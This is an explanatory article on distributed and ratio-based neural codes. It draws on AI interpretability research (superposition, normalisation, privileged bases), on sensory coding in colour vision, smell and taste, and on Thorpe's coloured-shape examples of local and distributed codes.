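# Distributed and ratio-based codes: how combinations and proportions of neurons represent a concept

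## How several neurons can carry one concept

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight learned in training, and adds up the results. Usually it then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer, listed in a row, form a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one axis for each neuron.

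Those vectors represent what the network has computed about its input, such as that a shape is green or that a text is in Arabic script. Researchers call a property that the network represents a feature, though they use the term loosely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any of them.

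The easiest arrangement to understand is a local code, in which each item has its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. They found neurons like that in vision models. Such neurons seemed rare in large language models, and researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. The most famous one, as Nick Cammarata (2026) recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

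A neuron like that is a poor sign of a cat on its own, but it can help identify one if other neurons indicate whether the picture shows an animal or a vehicle. In a distributed code, several neurons together represent an item, and each neuron helps to represent several items. A distributed code can be a set code, in which the set of active neurons identifies the item, or a ratio code, in which the proportions between their activations identify it. Two items in a ratio code can therefore use exactly the same neurons and still differ.

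### Counting sets

A layer can represent more concepts with sets of neurons than with single neurons because there are many more possible sets. In a layer of 100 neurons, a local code, with one neuron per concept, can represent 100 concepts. If each concept instead has its own set of five active neurons, there are (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520 possible sets.

The same arithmetic explains why observing a single neuron reveals so little. If all those sets were in use, each neuron would belong to 3,764,376 of them. Seeing one active neuron therefore rules out 95% of the sets but leaves millions. A second active neuron reduces the number to 152,096, a third to 4,656, a fourth to 96, and a fifth to one. Every neuron in this layer would look highly polysemantic to someone who studied it alone, even though the code as a whole is exact.

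A single neuron in the next layer can detect one particular set. It gives a weight of 1 to each of the five neurons in the set and 0 to the other 95, subtracts 4 from the sum, and applies ReLU. If active neurons always output 1, the detector outputs 1 when all five are active and 0 when any of them is inactive. But if activations can take other values, one neuron at 5 gives the same sum as five neurons at 1, and the detector fires even though the other four are inactive. A set code therefore works best when each neuron is either off or active at a fixed level.

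### Two neurons, two proportions

A ratio code depends on graded activations. Suppose concept P makes two neurons fire in the ratio 3:1, and concept Q makes them fire in the ratio 1:3. The activations (3, 1) and (6, 2) then both represent P, the second at twice the strength. Both neurons are active for both concepts, so a list of active neurons would not distinguish P from Q.

The direction of the activation vector represents the concept, and its length represents the concept's strength. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this idea to define linear representations in a 2024 note on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. Under his definition, a representation is linear if making a feature more intense scales its vector, and if the vectors of features that occur together are added.

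A weighted sum depends on both how well the activations match a concept's pattern and how large they are, so it can respond more to the wrong concept than to the right one. A detector for P that uses P's own proportions as weights computes 3a + b. This gives 10 for the weak P at (3, 1) but 12 for a strong Q at (2, 6).

One remedy is to divide 3a + b by both the length of the activation vector and the length of the weight vector. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for P and 0.6 for Q at any strength, so a threshold of, say, 0.8 separates P from Q. The other remedy is to subtract one neuron's activation from the other's and apply ReLU. Since a is always larger than b for P and smaller than b for Q, ReLU(a − b) is positive for P and zero for Q.

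| Input | (a, b) | 3a + b | Cosine with P | ReLU(a − b) | 3a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak P | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Strong P | (6, 2) | 20 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Weak Q | (1, 3) | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong Q | (2, 6) | 12 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak P and weak Q together | (4, 4) | 16 | 0.89 | 0 | 8 |

The cosine identifies the concept but discards its strength. A single neuron with weights of +1 and −1 can compute the contrast, which keeps the strength. Both methods fail when P and Q occur together, as the bottom row of the table shows. The vectors add up to (4, 4), so the cosine no longer clearly identifies either concept and the contrast misses P altogether.

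Choosing better weights solves this problem. If P has strength p and Q has strength q, then a = 3p + q and b = p + 3q, so 3a − b equals 8p regardless of q, because the weights (3, −1) are at right angles to Q's direction. This works only if there are no more concepts than neurons. If a third concept R has the proportion 1:1, then (4, 4) could mean R alone or P and Q together, and no weighting of two numbers can recover three unknown strengths. Representing more concepts than there are neurons by using overlapping directions is called superposition, and the false signal that one concept then adds to the reading of another is called interference.

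### What normalisation does to proportions

Division by length is also a standard operation inside transformers, the type of network behind Claude and Llama. A transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for each piece of text, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In the common "pre-norm" design, each layer works from a normalised copy of the vector. The original transformer used LayerNorm, while Llama uses the simpler RMSNorm (*Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures*, 2025). Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) call RMSNorm the de facto standard in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*.

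RMSNorm divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates, which is the square root of the average of their squares. For (3, 1) the root mean square is √5, and the result is about (1.34, 0.45). For (6, 2) it is √20, and the result is the same. RMSNorm therefore preserves the proportion between the coordinates but removes their overall strength. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), who introduced the method in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, describe it as forcing the vector onto a sphere of fixed radius.

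LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them, which changes their proportions. For example, (3, 1) becomes (1, −1), and after rescaling, so do (6, 2) and (100, 1). With only two neurons, LayerNorm preserves only which one was larger. A wide layer loses much less, because the subtraction removes just one direction out of hundreds or thousands, the one along which all coordinates increase equally. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that LayerNorm rescales the part of the vector perpendicular to that direction. Zhang and Sennrich's experiments suggest that networks hardly need the subtraction, since RMSNorm did as well or better without it.

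Both methods usually end by multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor called its gain. Gains of 1 and 2 would turn P's 3:1 ratio into 3:2 and Q's 1:3 into 1:6. This is harmless because the gains are the same for every input, so the next layer's weights can undo the scaling.

RMSNorm preserves some information about strength. Its divisor depends on every coordinate in the vector, so what survives is strength relative to the rest of the vector. If we add a third coordinate to the example, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 0) into roughly (1.64, 0.55, 0), but (3, 1, 10) into (0.50, 0.17, 1.65). P's two coordinates keep their 3:1 ratio, but the large, unrelated third coordinate shrinks them to less than a third of their former size, so a detector with a fixed threshold might miss P.

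### When the axes matter

So far we have written the vectors using one axis per neuron. Whether this is the natural choice depends on what the network does with them next.

Rotating the axes of the two-neuron example by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. P's coordinates change from (3, 1) to roughly (2.83, 1.41), and Q's from (1, 3) to roughly (2.83, −1.41). P's ratio changes from 3:1 to 2:1, but the lengths of both vectors and the cosine of 0.6 between them stay the same. If the next step only takes weighted sums, rotating its weights by the same angle leaves its outputs unchanged, so the network behaves the same with either set of axes.

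Applying a ReLU gives different results along the two sets of axes. Along the original axes, it leaves Q's activations (1, 3) unchanged, since both are positive. Along the turned axes, it sets the −1.41 to zero, and turning the result back gives (2, 2) instead of (1, 3). A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so its effect depends on which directions the neurons lie along. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they generally reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of this kind. They add that a privileged basis is only a minimal condition. It makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron means something, but doesn't guarantee that it does.

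Set codes need a privileged basis, because a rotation makes silent coordinates active and the set is lost. Ratio codes are still directions after a rotation, though the numbers in the ratio change. Some ratio codes can be rotated into local codes. If two concepts lie at right angles, such as (3, 1) and (−1, 3), a rotation can put each on its own axis. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, sets this case aside as only trivially distributed. P and Q lie 53 degrees apart, so no rotation can put both on axes.

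In a transformer, the privileged basis is inside the MLP layers, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit. By contrast, layers take from the residual stream and add to it through weighted sums. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) therefore argued in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour. The stream's coordinates should then mean no more than any other directions.

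Training can align some features with the coordinate axes of the residual stream, even though the model would compute the same thing in any basis. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values, which is very unlikely if features lie in random directions, since each feature would then spread thinly over all the coordinates. Yet when they rotated a version of the model with basis-independent normalisation, its performance barely changed. They tentatively attributed the alignment to Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights during training, because it scales its updates separately for each weight.

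In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the axes matter by running 627 sentences through 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most similar coordinate of another, then checked the match on sentences they had held back. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes did better in all 12 pairs of models they compared, but fell well short of the best rotation they found. A coordinate of these vectors carries a little more meaning than a random direction, which is weak support for reading coordinates one at a time.

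### Neurons as letters, concepts as words

Anthropic has explained distributed codes to the public by comparing them to spelling. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), which announced that the company had found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, says that neurons combine into features and features into the model's internal states, just as letters combine into words and words into sentences. Olah made the same comparison in WIRED that year. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* adds that a single letter, apart from exceptions such as "I", means nothing by itself.

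The comparison is accurate in its main point, which is that a small set of reusable parts can produce a huge vocabulary and that one part alone does not identify the whole. It becomes misleading if taken further.

"Art", "rat" and "tar" differ only in the order of their letters, so a set code would treat them as one word. Letters are also either present or absent, so English can't use a loud "a" with a faint "t" to mean one thing and a faint "a" with a loud "t" to mean another. P and Q, however, differ precisely in which neuron is more active.

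A bigger difference is that English prints words side by side, whereas a network represents many concepts at once on the same neurons. If "cat" and "dog" were printed on top of each other, with the order of the letters lost, the result could equally be "cod" and "tag". The ambiguity grows with the number of concepts present at once. Suppose the 100-neuron layer has a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts, each with a random set of five neurons. Two concepts with no neurons in common switch on ten, and those ten contain 250 other sets of five. Each of these has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of being in the vocabulary, so a phantom third concept, one that only appears to be present, turns up roughly one time in thirty. With three concepts at once the average rises to 0.4 phantoms, and with four it is about two. The full range of 75 million sets is therefore available only to a network that represents one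 concept at a time.

In Claude, features that share neurons tend to be related in meaning, whereas English words that share letters, such as "cat" and "car", mostly are not. When Anthropic measured how close Claude's features were by the neurons they had in common, the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*.

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the premise that a single neuron means nothing by itself. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata cautioned that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges,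 Kowal and others (2026) studied MLP neurons in a related model and also found that most have a single role, or one that far outweighs the others.

Part of the disagreement is about what "unrelated" means. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is involved both when a prompt is about a password-cracking program and when it is about the author of a Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its output has a single effect, which is to push the model towards the word "John" (the program is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

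This weakens the claim that single neurons are meaningless, but not the claim that a concept needs several of them. Shone and Dunlap themselves found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each piece of text to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

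If neurons are like letters and concepts are like words, researchers have no dictionary listing which combinations are words. Anthropic's information sheet acknowledges that "we don't know how that alphabet fits together". Researchers have to infer the list from the activations, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which search for recurring patterns. When the vector is a residual stream, even its individual coordinates are partly a matter of convention, because other axes would serve the model equally well. Anthropic described its millions of features as a small subset of the concepts Claude had learned, and estimated that finding the full set with the same techniques would take far more computing power than training the model had.

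## Colour, smell and taste: codes found in the senses

Physiologists have studied distributed codes in the senses for more than a century, in some cases one receptor at a time. The neurons in this section are living cells, and their activations are voltages or firing rates. Colour vision is the clearest ratio code of the three senses. Smell resembles a set code, but the set changes as the smell gets stronger. Researchers still disagree about whether the code for taste is distributed.

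### Why a single cone is colour-blind

Most people have three types of cone, the retinal cells that respond to daylight. L cones are most sensitive to long wavelengths, M cones to medium ones and S cones to short ones, though their ranges overlap considerably. A photon's wavelength affects how likely a cone is to absorb it. Once absorbed, the photon produces the same response whatever its wavelength, as *Color vision in insects* explains for photoreceptors in general. The cone's output therefore depends only on how many photons it absorbs. The physiologist William Rushton formulated this as the principle of univariance.

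*The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* illustrates the principle with three single-wavelength lights. Two have wavelengths on either side of a receptor's peak, where its sensitivity is half the maximum. The third is at the peak wavelength but half as intense as the others. The receptor gives the same output for all three, so nobody could tell from that output alone whether the light had changed in wavelength or in brightness.

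Comparing the responses of different cones resolves this. Suppose, for illustration, that a dim green light produces a response of 4 in the L cones and 6 in the M cones, while a dim orange light produces 8 and 2. Suppose also that doubling the intensity of either light doubles every response.

| Light | L | M | S | L share | M share | L − M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim green | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −2 |
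| Bright green | 8 | 12 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −4 |
| Dim orange | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Bright orange | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Dim violet | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bright violet | 2 | 2 | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The L cones respond with 8 to both bright green and dim orange, so their response alone can't distinguish the two. Each cone type's share of the total response can. The shares stay the same when the light doubles, so only the total reflects brightness. Colour scientists call the L and M shares chromaticity coordinates, which *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* defines as L/(L + M + S) and M/(L + M + S). The S share is the remainder.

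Later neurons, rather than the cones themselves, make this comparison. Some compare L signals with M signals, and others compare S signals with the combined L and M signals. A further channel carries overall brightness.

Like a − b in the two-neuron example, L − M separates the two colours by its sign, but its size depends on brightness. Some later stage has to compare the difference with the total to get a measure of hue that is independent of brightness. In this example, (L − M)/(L + M) is −0.2 for both greens and 0.6 for both oranges.

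### Different lights, same colour

If the dim green and dim orange lights shine on the same spot, the cone responses add up to L = 12, M = 8 and S = 0. A yellow light of a single wavelength could produce the same three numbers. Lights like these, which differ physically but affect all three cone types equally, are called metamers. Later processing cannot tell them apart, because the cones send the same signals for both. The two-neuron example has the same ambiguity, since (4, 4) could mean one concept or two others together.

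Metamers exist because each cone multiplies the light's power at every wavelength by its own sensitivity and adds up the results. A spectrum that might take hundreds of numbers to describe is reduced to three. James Clerk Maxwell measured the effect more than 150 years ago by having observers adjust the intensities of three spectral lights until the mixture matched a constant daylight, as *Deriving the cone fundamentals* recounts. Because such matches are additive, he could calculate how much of each standard light was needed to match any wavelength. Thomas Young had already explained that three lights are enough because the retina has three types of receptor. Colour screens rely on the same fact to imitate a scene's colours with only red, green and blue light.

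The loss matters less in practice because the metamers that experimenters use are rare in natural images, according to *The Demands of Geometry on Color Vision*. A code can be ambiguous in principle and still be reliable for the inputs it usually receives.

### Odours as sets of receptors

Smell uses far more receptor types than colour vision. Buck (2004), in her Nobel lecture *Unraveling the Sense of Smell*, put the number at about 350 in humans and 1,000 in mice. Each sensory neuron in the nose carries just one receptor type. Neurons with the same type send their signals to the same few glomeruli, small round structures in the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell.

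The classic evidence on how these receptors work together comes from *Combinatorial receptor codes for odors* (1999), by Malnic, Hirono, Sato and Buck. They exposed single mouse neurons to a series of odorants and used a fluorescent dye to see which odorants triggered a response. They then isolated each responsive neuron and identified the receptor gene it used. The odorants, at most 24, came from four chemical classes and had chains of four to nine carbon atoms. Buck's lecture shows the response profiles of 14 neurons.

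Each receptor recognised several odorants, each odorant activated several receptors, and different odorants activated different combinations. Even a small chemical change could alter the combination. An acid and an alcohol that differed only in their acid or alcohol group always had different receptor codes. The acids tested smell rancid, sour or sweaty, whereas the alcohols smell herbal, woody or of oranges.

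*A Large-Scale Analysis of Odor Coding in the Olfactory Epithelium* later extended the result from fourteen neurons to 3,000 mouse neurons and 125 odorants. The vast majority of odorants activated a unique set of neurons, usually two or more. Most neurons responded to a group of structurally related odorants, so similar molecules tend to activate overlapping sets.

Buck estimated that even if each odorant activated only three of a mouse's 1,000 receptor types, there could be almost a billion codes. That figure matches 1,000 × 999 × 998, which counts every set of three six times, once for each order. Counting each set once gives about 166 million codes for mice and about 7 million for humans, who have 350 receptor types. The human figure is still well above the 10,000 to 100,000 chemicals that people may be able to tell apart, according to an estimate Buck cites.

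### When a smell gets stronger

In the 1999 experiments, raising an odorant's concentration always activated additional receptors. This may be why some substances smell different at higher concentrations. Skatole, which occurs in both jasmine oil and mammalian faeces, smells flowery when weak and faecal when strong, and *Olfactory Receptor Multigene Family in Vertebrates* attributes the change to different receptor combinations.

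Hu, Ikegami and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration-Dependent Recruitment of Mammalian Odorant Receptors*, measured how much the set of activated receptors grows with concentration. They exposed mice to an odorant for an hour, then used RNA from the activated neurons to identify their receptors. Acetophenone activated 6 receptor types when diluted to 0.01% and 115 when undiluted. For a second odorant, TMT, the number rose from 3 to 68.

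The ranking of the receptors also changed. The two that responded most strongly to the weakest acetophenone dropped in rank as the concentration rose. The receptors that responded most strongly to undiluted acetophenone had shown no significant response at 1% or below.

A ratio code would be unaffected by stimulus strength only if all responses grew in the same proportion, but receptors saturate at different concentrations. Suppose receptor A has a maximum response of 10 and reaches half of it at a concentration of 1, while receptor B has a maximum of 30 and reaches half of it at 100. On a standard saturation curve, the response is the maximum times c/(c + h), where c is the concentration and h is the half-way point. At a concentration of 1, A responds with 5 and B with 0.3. At 1,000, A responds with 10 and B with 27. The ratio changes from about 17:1 in favour of A to nearly 3:1 in favour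 of B, and dividing each response by the total can't undo that change.

Whether smell looks like a local or a distributed code depends partly on the odorant concentration, and at very low concentrations the code is close to local. For *Mapping odorant sensitivities reveals a sparse but structured representation*, researchers presented 185 odorants to mice at concentrations chosen to activate only one or a few glomeruli each. The typical odorant activated two, and 29% of the glomeruli responded to only one odorant. The choice of concentrations explains some of this selectivity, but tuning was only slightly broader at ten times the concentration. In an earlier dataset, with concentrations about 1,000 times higher, the median odorant activated five glomeruli, and a quarter of the odorants activated 23 or more.

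Animals can still recognise many smells at different strengths, so some later stage must compensate. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* proposes that the brain identifies an odour from its most sensitive receptors. These respond first in each sniff, whatever the concentration, and the brain can ignore receptors that respond later. The alternative is to divide each signal by the overall activity, or normalise it. But the brain would then have to wait for the late signals too, which is hard to reconcile with animals acting on the earliest ones.

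Recordings from the olfactory bulb in *Rapid temporal processing in the olfactory bulb underlies concentration invariant odor identification* fit the primacy model. The set of neurons active early in a sniff was consistent across concentrations, while later activity varied strongly. The evidence in *Perceptual constancy for an odor* is more mixed. Mice perceived an unfamiliar odour as a different smell at high concentrations, where the glomerulus most sensitive to it was no longer the first to respond. After learning to associate the odour with food, they treated it as the same smell over a broad range of concentrations, even though that glomerulus still lagged behind others at high concentrations. The order in which glomeruli respond therefore can't fully explain why an odour smells the same at different concentrations.

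Deeper in the brain, some neurons do separate an odour's identity from its strength. *Odor identity coding by distributed ensembles of neurons* found that about 10% of cells in the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the bulb, had responses that depended on the odour but not on its concentration, for all three odours tested. Other cells in the same area still responded differently as concentration changed.

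### Mixtures and proportions

Proportions also matter when several odorants mix. According to *The perception of odor objects in everyday life*, rats can tell two-part mixtures apart by the ratio of their components, which helps them recognise a mixture at different concentrations.

In humans, walnut aroma arises mainly from two compounds in a 1:1 ratio. On its own, one smells of oatmeal and the other, sotolon, smells of fenugreek. Hopf, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Receptor Allosterism Governs the Coding of Configurational Walnut Aroma*, tested the oatmeal-scented compound on 766 variants of human receptors and found one receptor type that responded. The oatmeal-scented compound alone had no effect on the known receptor for sotolon, but in a 1:1 mixture it cut that receptor's maximum response to sotolon by 35%.

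Unlike the code for the two coloured lights, the code for the mixture is therefore not the sum of the codes for its parts. The odorants interact at the receptor, before any neuron compares signals. Hopf and colleagues worked with cultured cells, which showed no response at the concentrations found in walnuts, so the size of the effect in a person's nose is uncertain.

### The dispute over taste

The two main theories of taste, set out in *The neural processing of taste*, differ on whether the brain needs to compare receptors. According to the labelled-line theory, each neuron signals one quality, such as sweet or salty, so its activity is enough to identify the taste. This is a local code with many neurons for each item. According to the across-fibre pattern theory, associated with the psychologists Carl Pfaffmann and Robert Erickson, each nerve fibre helps to signal several qualities, and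 the brain identifies the taste from the pattern across the fibres.

The theories differ in how the code has to be read. A fibre that responds strongly to salt and weakly to acid is ambiguous in the same way as a single cone, because weak salt and strong acid could produce the same response. Only a comparison with other fibres would tell them apart. Labelled lines avoid this ambiguity and keep the parts of a mixture separate, because sweet and sour each activate their own fibres.

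Anatomy favours labelled lines, since taste cells on the tongue mostly carry receptors for a single quality, according to the review *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling*. The nerve fibres could still mix the signals, and pattern theorists have argued that any fibre will respond to any taste if the concentration is high enough. *Neuroscience of taste* counters this with recordings from four types of fibre, five of each, using seven substances at four concentrations. Each type responded to the same quality at every concentration. However, these are previously unpublished averages, and an average over five fibres can hide one that behaves differently.

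The best evidence on the other side comes from imaging many neurons at once in the geniculate ganglion, which relays taste signals from the tongue. In *Breadth of tuning in taste afferent neurons varies with stimulus strength*, 72% of neurons responded to a single quality when the stimulus was weak, but only 49% did at moderately higher concentrations, and the rest responded to several. As with smell, stronger stimuli made the code look more distributed.

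These percentages don't settle the dispute. *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling* compared two 2015 imaging studies and found that they had similar data but different conclusions. If half the neurons respond to one quality and half to several, the brain could rely on the first group or on the pattern across all of them. Measurements of tuning show what information the neurons carry. To find out which of that information the brain uses, researchers would have to change the activity of particular neurons and see whether the animal tastes something different.

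The usual measurements may also miss part of the code. *Neural Coding of Food Is a Multisensory, Sensorimotor Function* shows recordings from the rat brainstem in which neurons respond to a taste with an initial burst and then a longer period of steadier firing. For decades, researchers reduced such responses to the number or rate of spikes in a fixed interval, which discards any information in the spikes' timing.

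## Sixteen coloured shapes: four codes compared

Physiologists have to infer the code for a smell or a taste from recordings, but anyone can calculate exactly what an invented code can and cannot represent. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe set out four codes for the same small task, and Olah reinterpreted them in 2023. A layer of neurons that are either on or off has to represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Here the colours are red, green, blue and yellow, and the shapes are circle, square, triangle and star.

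### From sixteen neurons to four

Thorpe's local code has sixteen neurons, one for each object. A red circle turns on the red-circle neuron and nothing else.

The code that Thorpe called "semi-local" has eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape. A red circle turns on the red neuron and the circle neuron.

Four neurons are enough for the "highly distributed" code, also known as a dense code, because four on-off neurons have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. The assignment below is one of many, and it deliberately ignores colour and shape:

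| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0011 | 1100 | 0000 | 1111 |
| Green | 1101 | 0010 | 1110 | 0001 |
| Blue | 0110 | 0101 | 1010 | 1001 |
| Yellow | 1000 | 1011 | 0111 | 0100 |

Each neuron is on for eight of the sixteen objects. The fourth responds to the red circle, the blue square and the yellow triangle, among others. The red triangle has the pattern 0000, so the layer is in the same state for a red triangle as for an empty scene.

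Thorpe's "semi-distributed" code represents colour and shape separately, but the colours share neurons with one another, and so do the shapes. Olah describes it with two sums, A + B = green and D + E = square. Six neurons are enough to extend this scheme to four colours and four shapes. Green turns on A and B, red A and C, blue B and C, and yellow all three. A square turns on D and E, a circle D and F, a triangle E and F, and a star all three. A red circle therefore turns on A, C, D and F.

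### Two strategies under one name

Geoffrey Hinton, who simulated a scheme of this kind in 1981, did much to popularise the term "distributed representation". Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 book chapter *Distributed Representations* credited such codes with two main advantages, efficient use of units and automatic generalisation. For example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections of the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network then predicts that gorillas like onions too.

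Thorpe's codes show that a code can have one of the two advantages without the other. Suppose a later neuron learns to respond to red circles by increasing its weights from whichever neurons are active. In the colour-and-shape code, it will also respond partly to red squares and blue circles, which is reasonable. In the dense code above, it will respond partly to a blue square, because the last neuron is active in the patterns for both the red circle (0011) and the blue square (0101). It will not respond at all to a red square, whose pattern is 1100. Hinton and his co-authors noted that such interference is harmful when the items are unrelated.

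Olah explains that "distributed" covers two strategies. In composition, a network represents an object by combining separately represented features, such as red and circle. In superposition, it represents more items in a layer than the layer has neurons. The colour-and-shape code uses composition without superposition, since it has eight features and eight neurons. The dense code uses superposition without composition, and its features are the sixteen whole objects, as in the local code. The mixed code uses both strategies.

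On Olah's account, ranking the four codes from local to distributed by how few neurons they need mixes two separate dimensions, composition and superposition. Olah presented this distinction in an informal note and thought it quite possible that someone in neuroscience had drawn it before. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had already objected that "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly and called for a better taxonomy.

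### Why the two strategies compete

A counting argument shows why a layer cannot have the full benefit of both. If n features can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and each needs its own pattern of activity. A layer of m on-off neurons has only 2ᵐ patterns, so it needs at least as many neurons as there are features.

If only one item ever occurs at a time, the layer needs just one pattern per item, and m neurons can hold 2ᵐ items. Between these extremes lie layers in which a few features occur together. If at most two of the n features can be present, there are 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 possible scenes (none, one or two features), and this number must not exceed 2ᵐ. For a layer of 20 neurons, the limits are:

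| Features present at once | Most features that 20 neurons can hold |
|---|---|
| At most 1 | 1,048,575 |
| At most 2 | 1,447 |
| At most 3 | 184 |
| Any number | 20 |

Allowing a second feature reduces the layer's capacity by more than 99.8%. These figures are upper limits because they count patterns without accounting for how a later neuron would read them. Olah points out that reading items out of a fully packed code requires a nonlinearity.

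The number of neurons a code needs for the coloured shapes depends on what it must tell apart. If any set of objects can appear together, there are 2¹⁶ possible scenes, and telling them all apart takes sixteen neurons, so the local code uses no more neurons than it needs for that task. Reporting which colours and shapes are present, in any combination, takes eight neurons. Identifying a single object takes four.

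The limit applies only to features that combine freely, so colours that exclude one another need fewer neurons. Two neurons could represent the four colours and another two the four shapes, giving a four-neuron code that still composes objects from colour and shape. Olah calls the general case limited composition. Combinations that never or rarely occur leave gaps among the patterns, which a network can use to store more features. Networks can learn such arrangements during training when their features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

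### Two objects at once

The differences become clear when a red circle and a blue square appear together. Suppose a neuron is on if either object would turn it on.

| Code | Neurons | Red circle | Blue square | Both together | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | red circle | blue square | red circle, blue square | Correct |
| Colour and shape | 8 | red, circle | blue, square | red, blue, circle, square | Red square and blue circle |
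| Mixed | 6 | A, C, D, F | B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D, E, F | Yellow star |
| Dense | 4 | 0011 | 0101 | 0111 | Yellow triangle |

The local code can represent any set of different objects. The number of active neurons equals the number of objects, which fits the finding in *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* that counting is more efficient with local codes.

The dense code fails for every pair. It uses all sixteen patterns, so two merged patterns always look like a single object. In 65 of the 120 pairs, one pattern contains the other, so one of the objects disappears. In the remaining 55, the merged pattern matches a third object that is not there.

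A fault in one neuron has a similar effect. If the third neuron of the dense code stops working, the yellow triangle, 0111, turns into the blue square, 0101. Hinton and colleagues saw a comparable effect in a simulated network that had learned arbitrary meanings for 20 three-letter words, using 20 intermediate units that each took part in many words. Removing one of these units slightly raised the error rate for several words rather than deleting any one of them. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. This happened because connections among the output units tended to correct a damaged pattern to the nearest familiar one, which was sometimes the wrong one.

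The colour-and-shape code shows exactly which colours and shapes are present, but not which colour belongs to which shape. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem and illustrated it with dots on a plane. If one group of units represents horizontal positions and another represents vertical positions, two dots turn on two units in each group, and the units do not show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Of the 120 pairs of coloured shapes, 72 differ in both colour and shape, and each of these turns on the same units as the pair with the colours exchanged. The other 48 pairs share a colour or a shape, so they are unambiguous when the number of objects is known to be two.

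Graded activations solve part of this. If a neuron that both objects activate outputs 2, then green and red together give A = 2, B = 1 and C = 1 in the mixed code, which no longer looks like yellow. But the binding problem remains, because red + circle + blue + square gives the same sum in any order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) makes this point about modern networks that add feature vectors. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara is sitting on the duck.

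### Ways to restore the pairing

Giving every combination its own neuron removes the ambiguity, but the number of neurons needed grows quickly. Objects with ten attributes of four values each would need 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, neurons, compared with 40 for a code with one neuron per value. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton illustrates the problem by asking whether we have a neuron for a big, yellow Volkswagen, and whether the brain would set it aside in advance or create it when needed.

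Often a few combination neurons are enough. Hinton and colleagues described a tiny language in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. No weighting of single letters can separate the words from the non-words, since both groups contain the same letters. Adding one unit for "wi" and one for "le" solves the problem without a unit for every word. Each unit can also respond to many combinations to different degrees, so that the pattern across units identifies the pairing. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* argues that the explosion in the number of neurons comes mainly from assuming that each combination needs its own neuron.

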